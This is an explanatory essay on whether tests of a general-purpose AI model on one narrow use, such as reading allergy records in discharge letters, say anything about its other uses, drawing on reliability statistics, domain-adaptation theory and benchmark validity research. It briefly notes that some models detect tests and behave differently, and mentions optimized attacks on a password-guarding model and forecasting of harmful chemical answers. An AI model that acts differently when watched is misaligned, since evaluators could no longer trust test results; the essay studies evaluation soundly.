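# Can evaluations scoped to a narrow use say anything about general-purpose models?

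## The question and the terms it needs

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and people put it to uses its developer did not list in advance. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A scoped evaluation tests such a model, or a product that contains one, on a single defined use, with stated inputs, users and criteria for success. A bank or hospital that wants a model for one job can run such a test and get a fairly clear answer about that job. It is much less clear what the answer implies for the model's other jobs, and researchers and regulators disagree about it.

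Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to check whether discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when patients go home, record a penicillin allergy. Staff test the model on 1,000 old letters, compare its answers with those of a pharmacist who read the same letters, and find no errors. The hospital puts the model into service. A few months later, staff are also using it to get dosing advice, draft replies to complaints and write code, though nobody has tested it on these tasks. How much should the result on the letters reassure the hospital about these other uses?

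### The model and the system around it

The things called "the same model" in this story differ a lot. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and others, and found that definitions often blur the line between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training sets and that usually stay fixed afterwards) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that ties the parts together. The system therefore includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) and any database from which the product fetches documents. For practical purposes,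 the system is the product a user meets, made up of the model and its instructions, tools, filters, interface and human checks.

The hospital tested a system that applied one fixed question to one letter at a time and answered yes or no, with no user typing anything. The dosing adviser has the same weights, but almost everything about the inputs has changed. It takes free-form questions from tired people who may leave out the patient's weight, it may have access to a drug database, and it answers in prose that somebody might act on. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make one model behave very differently on tasks that seem similar. A Chinese court has distinguished a system from its underlying model in a criminal case. As Sun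 and colleagues recount, it convicted the developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and faulted them rather than the model because the components they had added had led the model to produce it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) comes close to saying that people should only test whole systems, because a test of the bare model no longer represents how the product performs and outsiders often cannot separate the parts anyway. The paper also acknowledges a drawback. If a system can search the internet, a question about past events measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The hospital would have the same problem with a dosing adviser that looks up every dose. The adviser may score perfectly, but the score would be little guide to how it performs when the lookup fails.

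Not everyone divides the terms this way. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, one "model" may have many versions with different tools, tuning or safeguards. How the model is tested matters more than the label, and the Code asks signatories to test with tools and surrounding software that match the expected use.

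### It can, it usually does, it tends to

People who say that a model "passed" may mean any of three things, and the 1,000 letters bear differently on each.

Capability is what a model can do when it is set up and prompted well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, under which a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". This definition separates having an ability from displaying it on a given occasion, so successes and failures do not count equally as evidence. A thousand right answers are strong evidence that a model can find a penicillin allergy in a letter, but fifty wrong answers would be weaker evidence that it cannot, since a better instruction might have corrected them. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

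Even a perfect score may not show that a model has the ability being tested. If the word "penicillin" occurred only in the letters of allergic patients, a plain word search would also have scored 1,000 out of 1,000, but it would have gone wrong on the first letter that read "treated with penicillin, no reaction". This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Position* (2025) calls for a theory of capability behind every test and criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining the term.

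Psychometrics, the science of testing people, does have a precise model, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance of success always rises with ability, and it is one half when θ equals b. The parameter a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

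Reliability is how often a system succeeds on the inputs it meets in a given use. It depends on the operational profile, which is the set of inputs that arrive in that use and how often each one occurs. If next month's letters resemble the old ones, the hospital has directly measured reliability on the allergy question, although zero errors in 1,000 is still consistent with a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000. The hospital has not measured reliability on dosing advice, because none of the 1,000 inputs was a dosing question.

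Capability and reliability can improve at different rates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They define reliability more broadly than a success rate, as consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictable failure, and limits on the harm when something goes wrong. To score consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². A task that the model always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1, and a task that it gets right half the time scores 0.

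This matters to the hospital once the model makes any errors. If staff had found 20 errors with one run per letter, they could not have known whether the model fails on 20 letters every time or on 40 letters half the time. Asking twice would expose many of the doubtful letters if the errors were intermittent, but none if they were consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also note that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", so a modest model might be the better choice for the allergy question and unsuitable for everything else.

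Propensity is what a model tends to do when several courses are open to it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the contrast in almost the same words: capability is what the subject can do, propensity what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is perfectly able to assign staff to tasks well but favours one gender when it does so. More of a tendency is not always better, so they replace the single difficulty b with a lower and an upper limit:

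$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ falls between the two limits. One tendency they measured is the willingness to make claims about things one does not know. In the hospital, a model that is too willing invents a dose when the patient's weight is missing, while one that is not willing enough refuses to answer a routine question.

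The allergy test provides hardly any evidence about this. It asked for a yes or a no, which gave the model little opportunity to bluff, flatter a doctor or obey an instruction hidden in a letter. Claims that a model never does something are even harder to support, because they cover situations that no tester thought of. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This is unlikely to affect a yes-or-no question about a letter, but it is more likely to affect a test of whether a model would help a patient deceive a doctor.

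These terms overlap. The EU Code, for example, lists "lack of performance reliability" among a model's propensities, next to discriminatory bias and resistance to changes in its goals. Distinguishing them is still useful because each requires a different improvement in testing: more samples for reliability, better elicitation for capability, and situations in which the model has a real choice for propensity.

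### From one use to the next, and to all of them

The most modest inference is from a system's test results to its later performance in the same use. This inference assumes that neither the system nor the letters change. The system changes when the supplier updates the model, and a new letter template or a newly opened maternity ward can change the letters. A difference between the inputs or conditions of the test and those of use is called a distribution shift.

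Even "the same use" is hard to define. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) notes that the number of uses a system has depends on how finely we divide them. A question about latex allergy could be a new use, or the old one with a word changed. The hospital would probably call it the old one, and would probably be right, but the 1,000 answers about penicillin can't show that the two uses are the same.

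Generalizing from one use to another, such as from allergies to doses, requires the further assumptions that both uses draw on the same ability and that the new one is not much harder. Both involve reading clinical text, but dosing also takes arithmetic, pharmacology and the judgment to ask for a missing weight. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. The EU Code suggests that testers support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The hospital could do that for doses, and it would find more differences than similarities.

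Inferring how a model performs across all uses is harder still, because nobody has a list of those uses and so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. A claim about all uses is also easier to disprove than to prove. A single invented allergy would refute the claim that the model never invents clinical facts, but a thousand letters without invented facts would not establish it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some safety cases rest on an inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries. If this claim is true, it covers every use at once, in the complaints office as much as on the ward. But the evidence for it is that the system failed to do the harmful thing in tests, and how convincing that is depends on how thorough the elicitation was,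 meaning the testers' efforts to draw out the system's full ability.

### Why tests grew up around a fixed purpose

Testers chose narrow tests because a product's intended use gives them nearly everything a test needs. Intended use means the purpose, users and setting for which a maker offers a product and for which assessors judge it. Wang and colleagues describe how this worked for older, task-specific AI, such as a program that scores loan applications. The developer trained the program on past cases with known outcomes and held some cases back. The evaluator ran the program on those held-back cases and counted the errors. It was obvious what to test because the program had only one job, and the scope was limited because the inputs were all loan applications. Another evaluator with the same data could repeat the test and get the same error count.

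Most of this is lost with a general-purpose model. A language model is trained, roughly, to predict missing text, and no customer buys it for that. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues call the link between scores on those tests and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous".

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that people also use personal computers and medicines in ways their makers did not intend, but points out that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose. Because a general-purpose model is meant to be used in many ways, its developer may have no specific intended use for a tester to evaluate.

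The European Commission proposed an AI Act organised around intended purpose in 2021 and then had to fit ChatGPT into it, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount. The Act as passed has a separate category for models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". In medicine, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of devices that run on generative AI. Regulators could respond with either model-level or application-level approval. Model-level approval assesses a model once, and the result is meant to hold for all the products that contain it. Application-level approval assesses each product and use separately, so a hospital would need a new test before using a model for dosing questions, and perhaps another before using it in the complaints office.

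### Two starting intuitions

Many engineers and lawyers start from the idea that a test shows only what it tested. A model that reads letters without error may still multiply badly, and it will sound just as fluent when it does, so users get no warning. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) builds on this idea constructively, arguing that if breadth is what matters, evaluators should measure breadth and consistency across tasks directly instead of inferring them from an abstract notion of intelligence.

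The opposite view is that different uses draw on shared abilities, so evidence from one use can apply to others. Medical examiners test doctors on a sample of cases and trust that those who do well have abilities that will carry over to other patients. In August 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, floated a similar competency assessment for generative AI devices, inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

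The psychometric formula expresses the same idea exactly, since θ belongs to the test-taker and only b belongs to the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer some support for it for propensities. They pushed models from six families toward a tendency or its opposite, estimated the tendency's strength on one benchmark, and could then predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The estimates did transfer, though they made their test questions easy so that answers would depend on the tendency rather than on difficulty.

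A perfect score on the allergy test gives the optimist limited evidence, because models of very different ability can achieve it. If a is 1 and a model's ability is seven units above the difficulty of the allergy question, the model answers 99.9 per cent of letters correctly and has about a 40 per cent chance of getting all 1,000 letters right. On a dosing question seven units harder, it is right half the time. A model with twice that margin would almost certainly get all 1,000 letters right, and would answer the dosing question correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The allergy questions are too easy to separate the two models, but harder letters would help.

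They would not help if reading and dosing depend on different abilities, each with its own θ. Examiners know from long experience which skills go together in human candidates: someone who can work out a paediatric dose can nearly always read a letter. Whether skills go together in the same way in a language model is an empirical question, but the formula assumes they do.

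## What statistics allows one to infer from a test on one use

A short calculation shows why 1,000 letters without an error still leave room for a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000. Suppose the system gets each letter wrong with probability p, and an error on one letter makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n right answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

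$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000 letters, the limit is 0.3 per cent, because at any higher error rate fewer than one such test in twenty would show no errors. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero, but 1,000 letters are too few to tell.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it will complete the next n tasks without failure, when tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. By that measure, the hospital's limit is not very reassuring, because a system that errs on 0.3 per cent of letters has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the next 1,000 without a mistake.

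*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that even this modest conclusion requires test inputs drawn independently and at random from the operational profile, a system that stays the same, and accurate marking. Suppose the 1,000 letters came from only 50 doctors, each with a habitual phrasing that the system either always reads correctly or always misreads. The hospital would then have only 50 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 6 per cent. If the letters were independent but the pharmacist overlooked one error in five, the limit would be about 0.38 per cent. After a new system prompt or an update to the weights, the test no longer supports a conclusion about the system in service, and testing the old version on more letters would not change that.

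Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious limits from failure-free tests without assuming that the tests are independent. They include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. The tests must still represent the use.

### From one use to all of them

Suppose now that the letters make up 1 per cent of what staff ask the model to do, and that the hospital assumes nothing about the other 99 per cent. The overall error rate is the average of the rates in the separate uses, weighted by their share of the traffic. In the worst case, the system is wrong every time outside the letters:

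$$0.01 \times 0.003 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.99003$$

A thousand clean letters lower the upper limit on overall error from 100 per cent to about 99 per cent, and infinitely many would lower it by only another 0.003 percentage points. Everyone expects the system to get some dosing questions right, but that expectation has to rest on something other than the letters, such as experience with similar models.

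The mix of inputs affects how often a model succeeds, even when a test covers all of them. Zhao cites a result from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach*, in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another, though most people would call both the same task. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, GPT-4o would succeed about 87 per cent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed about 59 per cent of the time.

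The worst-case argument extends to any two distributions of inputs. Let P be the distribution in the test and Q the distribution in use, and let A be the set of inputs that the system gets wrong. The error rate is P(A) in the test and Q(A) in use. These cannot differ by more than the largest difference to be found for any set of inputs B:

$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; \text{error in test} + \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)|$$

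The last term is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. For the hospital it is 0.99, so the limit comes to 99.3 per cent. (This is slightly looser than the earlier figure because the general formula does not scale down the errors on letters to their 1 per cent share.)

The formula takes for granted that a given input has the same right answer in both settings. That may be false. One hospital may record "penicillin upsets her stomach" as an allergy while another records it as a side effect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow for this in a theorem about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. They write S for the source setting, where the marked examples come from, and T for the target setting, where the classifier h will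 work:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\{E_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\; E_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\}$$

Here ε is the error rate, D the distribution of inputs, and f the rule that gives the right answer. The final term measures how often the two settings disagree about the right answer. The distance d₁ is twice the total variation distance, so the bound is looser than it needs to be. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts every difference between the settings, even one that has no effect on the answers, such as a new letterhead.

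Their second theorem replaces it with a distance that counts only differences that could matter to some set H of classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The middle term is the largest difference between the source and target settings in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in H achieves.

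All three terms are necessary. Without the test error, a system that misread every letter would be forecast to make no errors on the next batch of similar letters. The distance is needed because a classifier could judge every letter correctly and every proposed dose wrongly, while another classifier in H judges both correctly. The test error and λ would then both be zero, but the error on doses would be 100 per cent. λ is needed because two hospitals could receive identical letters but apply opposite definitions of an allergy. A classifier that is perfect in the first hospital would then always be wrong in the second, although the test error and the distance are both zero.

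Ben-David and colleagues show that the hospital could estimate the distance without marked answers, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring how well it does. Any decent classifier would separate discharge letters from dosing questions almost perfectly, so the distance would be close to its maximum and the bound would be useless. The omitted sampling term is also a problem for large neural networks, because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of H. With a VC dimension of a billion, the term falls below 1 only after roughly a trillion unmarked inputs from each setting.

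A better method would not remove the difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that a learner with right answers only from the source setting cannot be sure of success unless the two input distributions are similar and some single classifier does well on both, even if every input keeps the same right answer. A popular remedy is to reweight the source examples to resemble the new ones, but the researchers found pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly worsens it in the other. Their proofs concern training rather than testing, but an evaluator who has marked answers only for letters is in much the same position.

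### The price of testing every use

The hospital could test every use instead of inferring from one. For a single use, 299 trials without an error show at 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing 1,000 uses this way takes 299,000 trials. But each test has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a use whose error rate is exactly 1 per cent, so if all 1,000 uses had that rate, about 50 would pass. To be 95 per cent confident in all 1,000 verdicts together, the hospital can divide the 5 per cent risk equally among the uses, which allows each a risk of 0.005 per cent and requires 986 trials without an error per use.

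That is 986,000 trials in all. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to mark each answer, the marking alone takes nearly 33,000 hours. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, would complete 986 trials without an error only 37 per cent of the time, so it would fail the test for about 630 of the 1,000 uses. Testers can allow a few errors per use, but then they need more trials. The calculation also assumes that testers have a list of the 1,000 uses.

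A random sample of the whole traffic takes far fewer tests and needs no list of uses. If 299 random draws contain no errors, that is enough to show that overall error is below 1 per cent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version of this idea for unreleased models, in which testers observe how the new model behaves in realistic conversation contexts. But the overall rate is an average, which makes it the wrong measure for a rare use where errors are dangerous, such as paediatric dosing. A use that makes up half a per cent of the traffic could fail every time and the system would still meet the 1 per cent standard.

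### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met a more extreme form of this problem when they put software into aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. This is less absurd than it sounds: over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program met it. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

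$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has even odds of running that long again without failure. Establishing even odds of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Strong prior beliefs reduce the testing time needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. In another example, Littlewood and Strigini wanted a median of a million hours to the next failure after only a thousand hours of testing. The observer had to believe in roughly that figure before the test began. They also considered other sources of confidence, including a developer's good record, and concluded that these helped but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

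Redundancy does not avoid the problem of measuring very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. To establish independence by experiment, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, and those joint failures are too rare to measure.

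A hospital that uses a second model to check the first cannot simply multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an input one program fails on is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Most uses of a language model can tolerate far more errors than a flight computer can. But some claims about models imply ultra-high reliability, such as "It will not give anyone working instructions for a nerve agent" when the model answers billions of queries.

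### When the mix of inputs changes

Littlewood and Strigini also said that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30, because engineers can measure load and its effects vary smoothly. Software has no such scale, and it tends to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared, on average, only once in some 5,000 years of running. A change of use may leave such a fault dormant or trigger it daily.

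Later work showed that some evidence from testing one use can apply to another. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) takes a bound on the failure rate and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the new use runs each segment of the code. To derive the original bound, suppose a single fault causes a failure with probability p on each input. The probability that it survives T tests undetected is about e^(−pT), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is pe^(−pT), which can never exceed 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. The contribution is limited because testing would probably have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures, while one that causes rare failures adds little to the failure rate. In some cases, Bishop could derive a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in operational profile.

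This is about the best the hospital could hope for, but it requires knowing which code an input runs. A language model uses much the same weights to process a letter and a dosing question, so even if the new use runs those weights just as often, the hospital can't infer that the model will handle it correctly.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treated the case where testers know the classes of input but tested them in the wrong proportions. A simple version of such a calculation shows what is possible. Suppose class i makes up a share wᵢ of the new use and received nᵢ clean tests. The worst case puts all the remaining errors in the class with the fewest tests for its share, which gives an upper limit of about

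$$3 \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the hospital tested 900 surgical letters and 100 maternity letters, and after a reorganisation half of its letters come from maternity. The limit rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 × 0.5/100, or 1.5 per cent, so the old test is still informative, but much less so. For a class with no tests, the fraction is infinite, and the only safe assumption is that the system always fails on it. Zhao makes the general point that weighting cannot replace observations from regions that the test left out.

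### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

The rule of three uses only the fact that each clean answer contained no error. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer in the test might produce a harmful one in 1 try out of 10,000. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, this probability differs from prompt to prompt, and the highest values show how close the model came to failing.

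They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top scores will lie close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method is to fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size, so the worst prompt in 10,000 would elicit the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

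Jones and colleagues tried forecasting risk at a large scale from a small test, using prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events that never occurred in the small test. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, which is still far too small to reach the billions of queries that popular models receive.

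The method needs the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens otherwise, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) did in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They found that the forecast assumes both that the line stays straight and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be worst. Even a random sample from the same distribution can miss those prompts. In one of their experiments, a model guards a secret password, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts are attacks that a computer has optimized against the model. A random test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

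The forecast was also too low on real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. In the password experiment, its squared error more than quadrupled when the test used only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment used the others. They also prove that two distributions can be very close by common measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, once the deployment is large enough. A small distance between test and use would therefore limit the average error, but it doesn't limit how bad the worst single failure can be.

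Other methods search deliberately for rare failures and then correct their estimates for that search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling takes too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so that six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. They could estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations.

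However, their estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they warn readers not to treat the estimates as rates in deployment. The probability depends on both the model and the prompts, so a forecast built on discharge letters could cover the next 100,000 discharge letters but not doses.

### Why "never" is hard to prove

A single counterexample refutes a claim of "never", but clean results support it only gradually. Suppose the hospital starts with equal odds on two possibilities: the system never misreads a letter, or it misreads 1 in 100. After 1,000 clean letters, the probability of "never" is above 99.99 per cent. But if the alternative is 1 misreading in 100,000 letters, the same result raises the probability of "never" only from 50 to 50.2 per cent. Clean results quickly rule out large error rates but provide little evidence against small ones, and no finite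 number of letters can rule out all of them. The letter test does not change the probability of errors on doses at all unless the hospital already has some reason to link doses to letters.

A failure also supports only limited conclusions. It refutes the universal claim, but one misread letter does not show that the system is bad at doses. Even the error rate on letters remains uncertain, since one error in 1,000 is compatible with a rate anywhere from roughly 0.005 to 0.5 per cent. When the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability, one success is enough to show that it does, and failures prove little.

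### What would let the evidence travel

The hospital therefore needs an assumption that connects the two uses. The simplest of a few candidates is known overlap. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in the new use as it was in the test, the error rate in the new use is at most k times the error rate in the test. This is why part of the evidence remained usable for maternity letters, which became five times as common. The approach requires good knowledge of both profiles, but no theory of how the model works. It gives no useful limit for doses, where k is infinite.

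One could infer more from the test by assuming smoothness, meaning that the chance of an error changes only gradually as the input changes. A clean result on one letter would then also cover similar letters that nobody tested. Littlewood and Strigini saw no grounds for assuming this about software, and there is some reason to doubt it for language models too. Zhao cites an experiment in which format changes that preserved meaning moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The model may therefore have very different error rates on letters that a pharmacist would consider similar. Smoothness could still hold under another measure of similarity, but someone would have to find that measure and check it.

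The remaining candidate, a shared mechanism, is the one that could connect letters to doses. If the same internal process handles both, a letter that tests the process hard is also evidence about doses, however different the two look. The psychometric formula assumes this when it gives a model a single ability θ. If one ability underlies two tasks, models that do better on the first should generally do better on the second, which researchers can check without looking inside any model.

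## Whether scores on some tasks predict scores on others

Researchers need scores from many models on many tasks to find out whether models that read letters well also tend to get doses right. Developers now publish plenty of these scores, but interpreting them is harder than finding them. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a test result is evidence of anything broader than the test, and researchers who study language models have begun to use their answers.

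### When a score counts as evidence of an ability

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a trait such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between the trait, other traits and things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that makers of language-model benchmarks should draw up such a network before writing any questions.

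In Freiesleben's example, the researcher first writes down what reasoning consists of, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and how it should relate to other abilities. In humans, reasoning correlates with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and should have little to do with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a test for each narrow task, combines the results into a reasoning score, and compares that score with others across many models. If it correlates with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores, that is some evidence that it measures reasoning.

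The hospital could do a small version of this for "reading clinical letters". Models that do well on the penicillin question should also do well at listing a patient's current drugs, and their scores should not depend on the letterhead. If those models are no better than the rest at listing drugs, the test on the 1,000 letters measured something narrower than reading.

When the data contradict the network, it may be unclear whether the test or the network is wrong. For example, some studies have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the human pattern. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because the field has little practice in validating its tests, but accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people.

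The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, that an ability must exist and cause the scores for a test to measure it. Such an ability is close to the shared mechanism that would let evidence about letters count as evidence about doses. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now, because research on the insides of language models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. A shared mechanism would make scores correlate, but they can also correlate for other reasons.

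Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats validity as a property of the conclusion somebody draws from a score, so one test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt his approach to machine learning. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A broad conclusion usually needs several steps. For the hospital they would look roughly like this:

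| Step | What the hospital would be claiming | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on the next letters as on the 1,000 | The model is independent of the test letters, which are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other sets of letters and on similar questions | Scores stay stable when the data or the question changes, and remain informative under other ways of scoring |
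| Conceptualization | It can read clinical letters | The question captures what matters in reading, the letters cover the full range, and the score reflects good reading |
| Decision | The hospital should use it | The decision reflects the real costs and benefits, treats groups of patients fairly and causes no wider harm |

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if any span fails. The statistics of random sampling apply only to the generalization step.

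Freiesleben and Zezulka try the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which reported error rates fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. Other researchers later built a new test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up fairly well on other image collections. The results therefore support conclusions about which of two models classifies images better, but not about a model's error rate outside ImageNet. The hospital needs to know how often the model will be wrong about doses, so knowing that it would be wrong less often than a competitor is of little use.

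### How much evidence benchmark makers supply

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark makers deal with these problems in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

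About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12 per cent of cases the makers chose their questions solely because the data were easy to get, and in another 27 per cent this was part of the reason. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fifty-three per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 35 per cent compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, the least that Cronbach and Meehl's approach would require.

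One of their examples shows how a convenient source of questions can mislead. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. They sit it without calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how it handles the same kind of problem with large numbers. The hospital's letters could have a similar flaw if staff took them all from one ward where the doctors write clearly.

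The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Despite these weaknesses, its figures are bad enough to show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the ability it measures. A badly named test can still predict scores on other tests, and researchers need only the scores to check whether it does.

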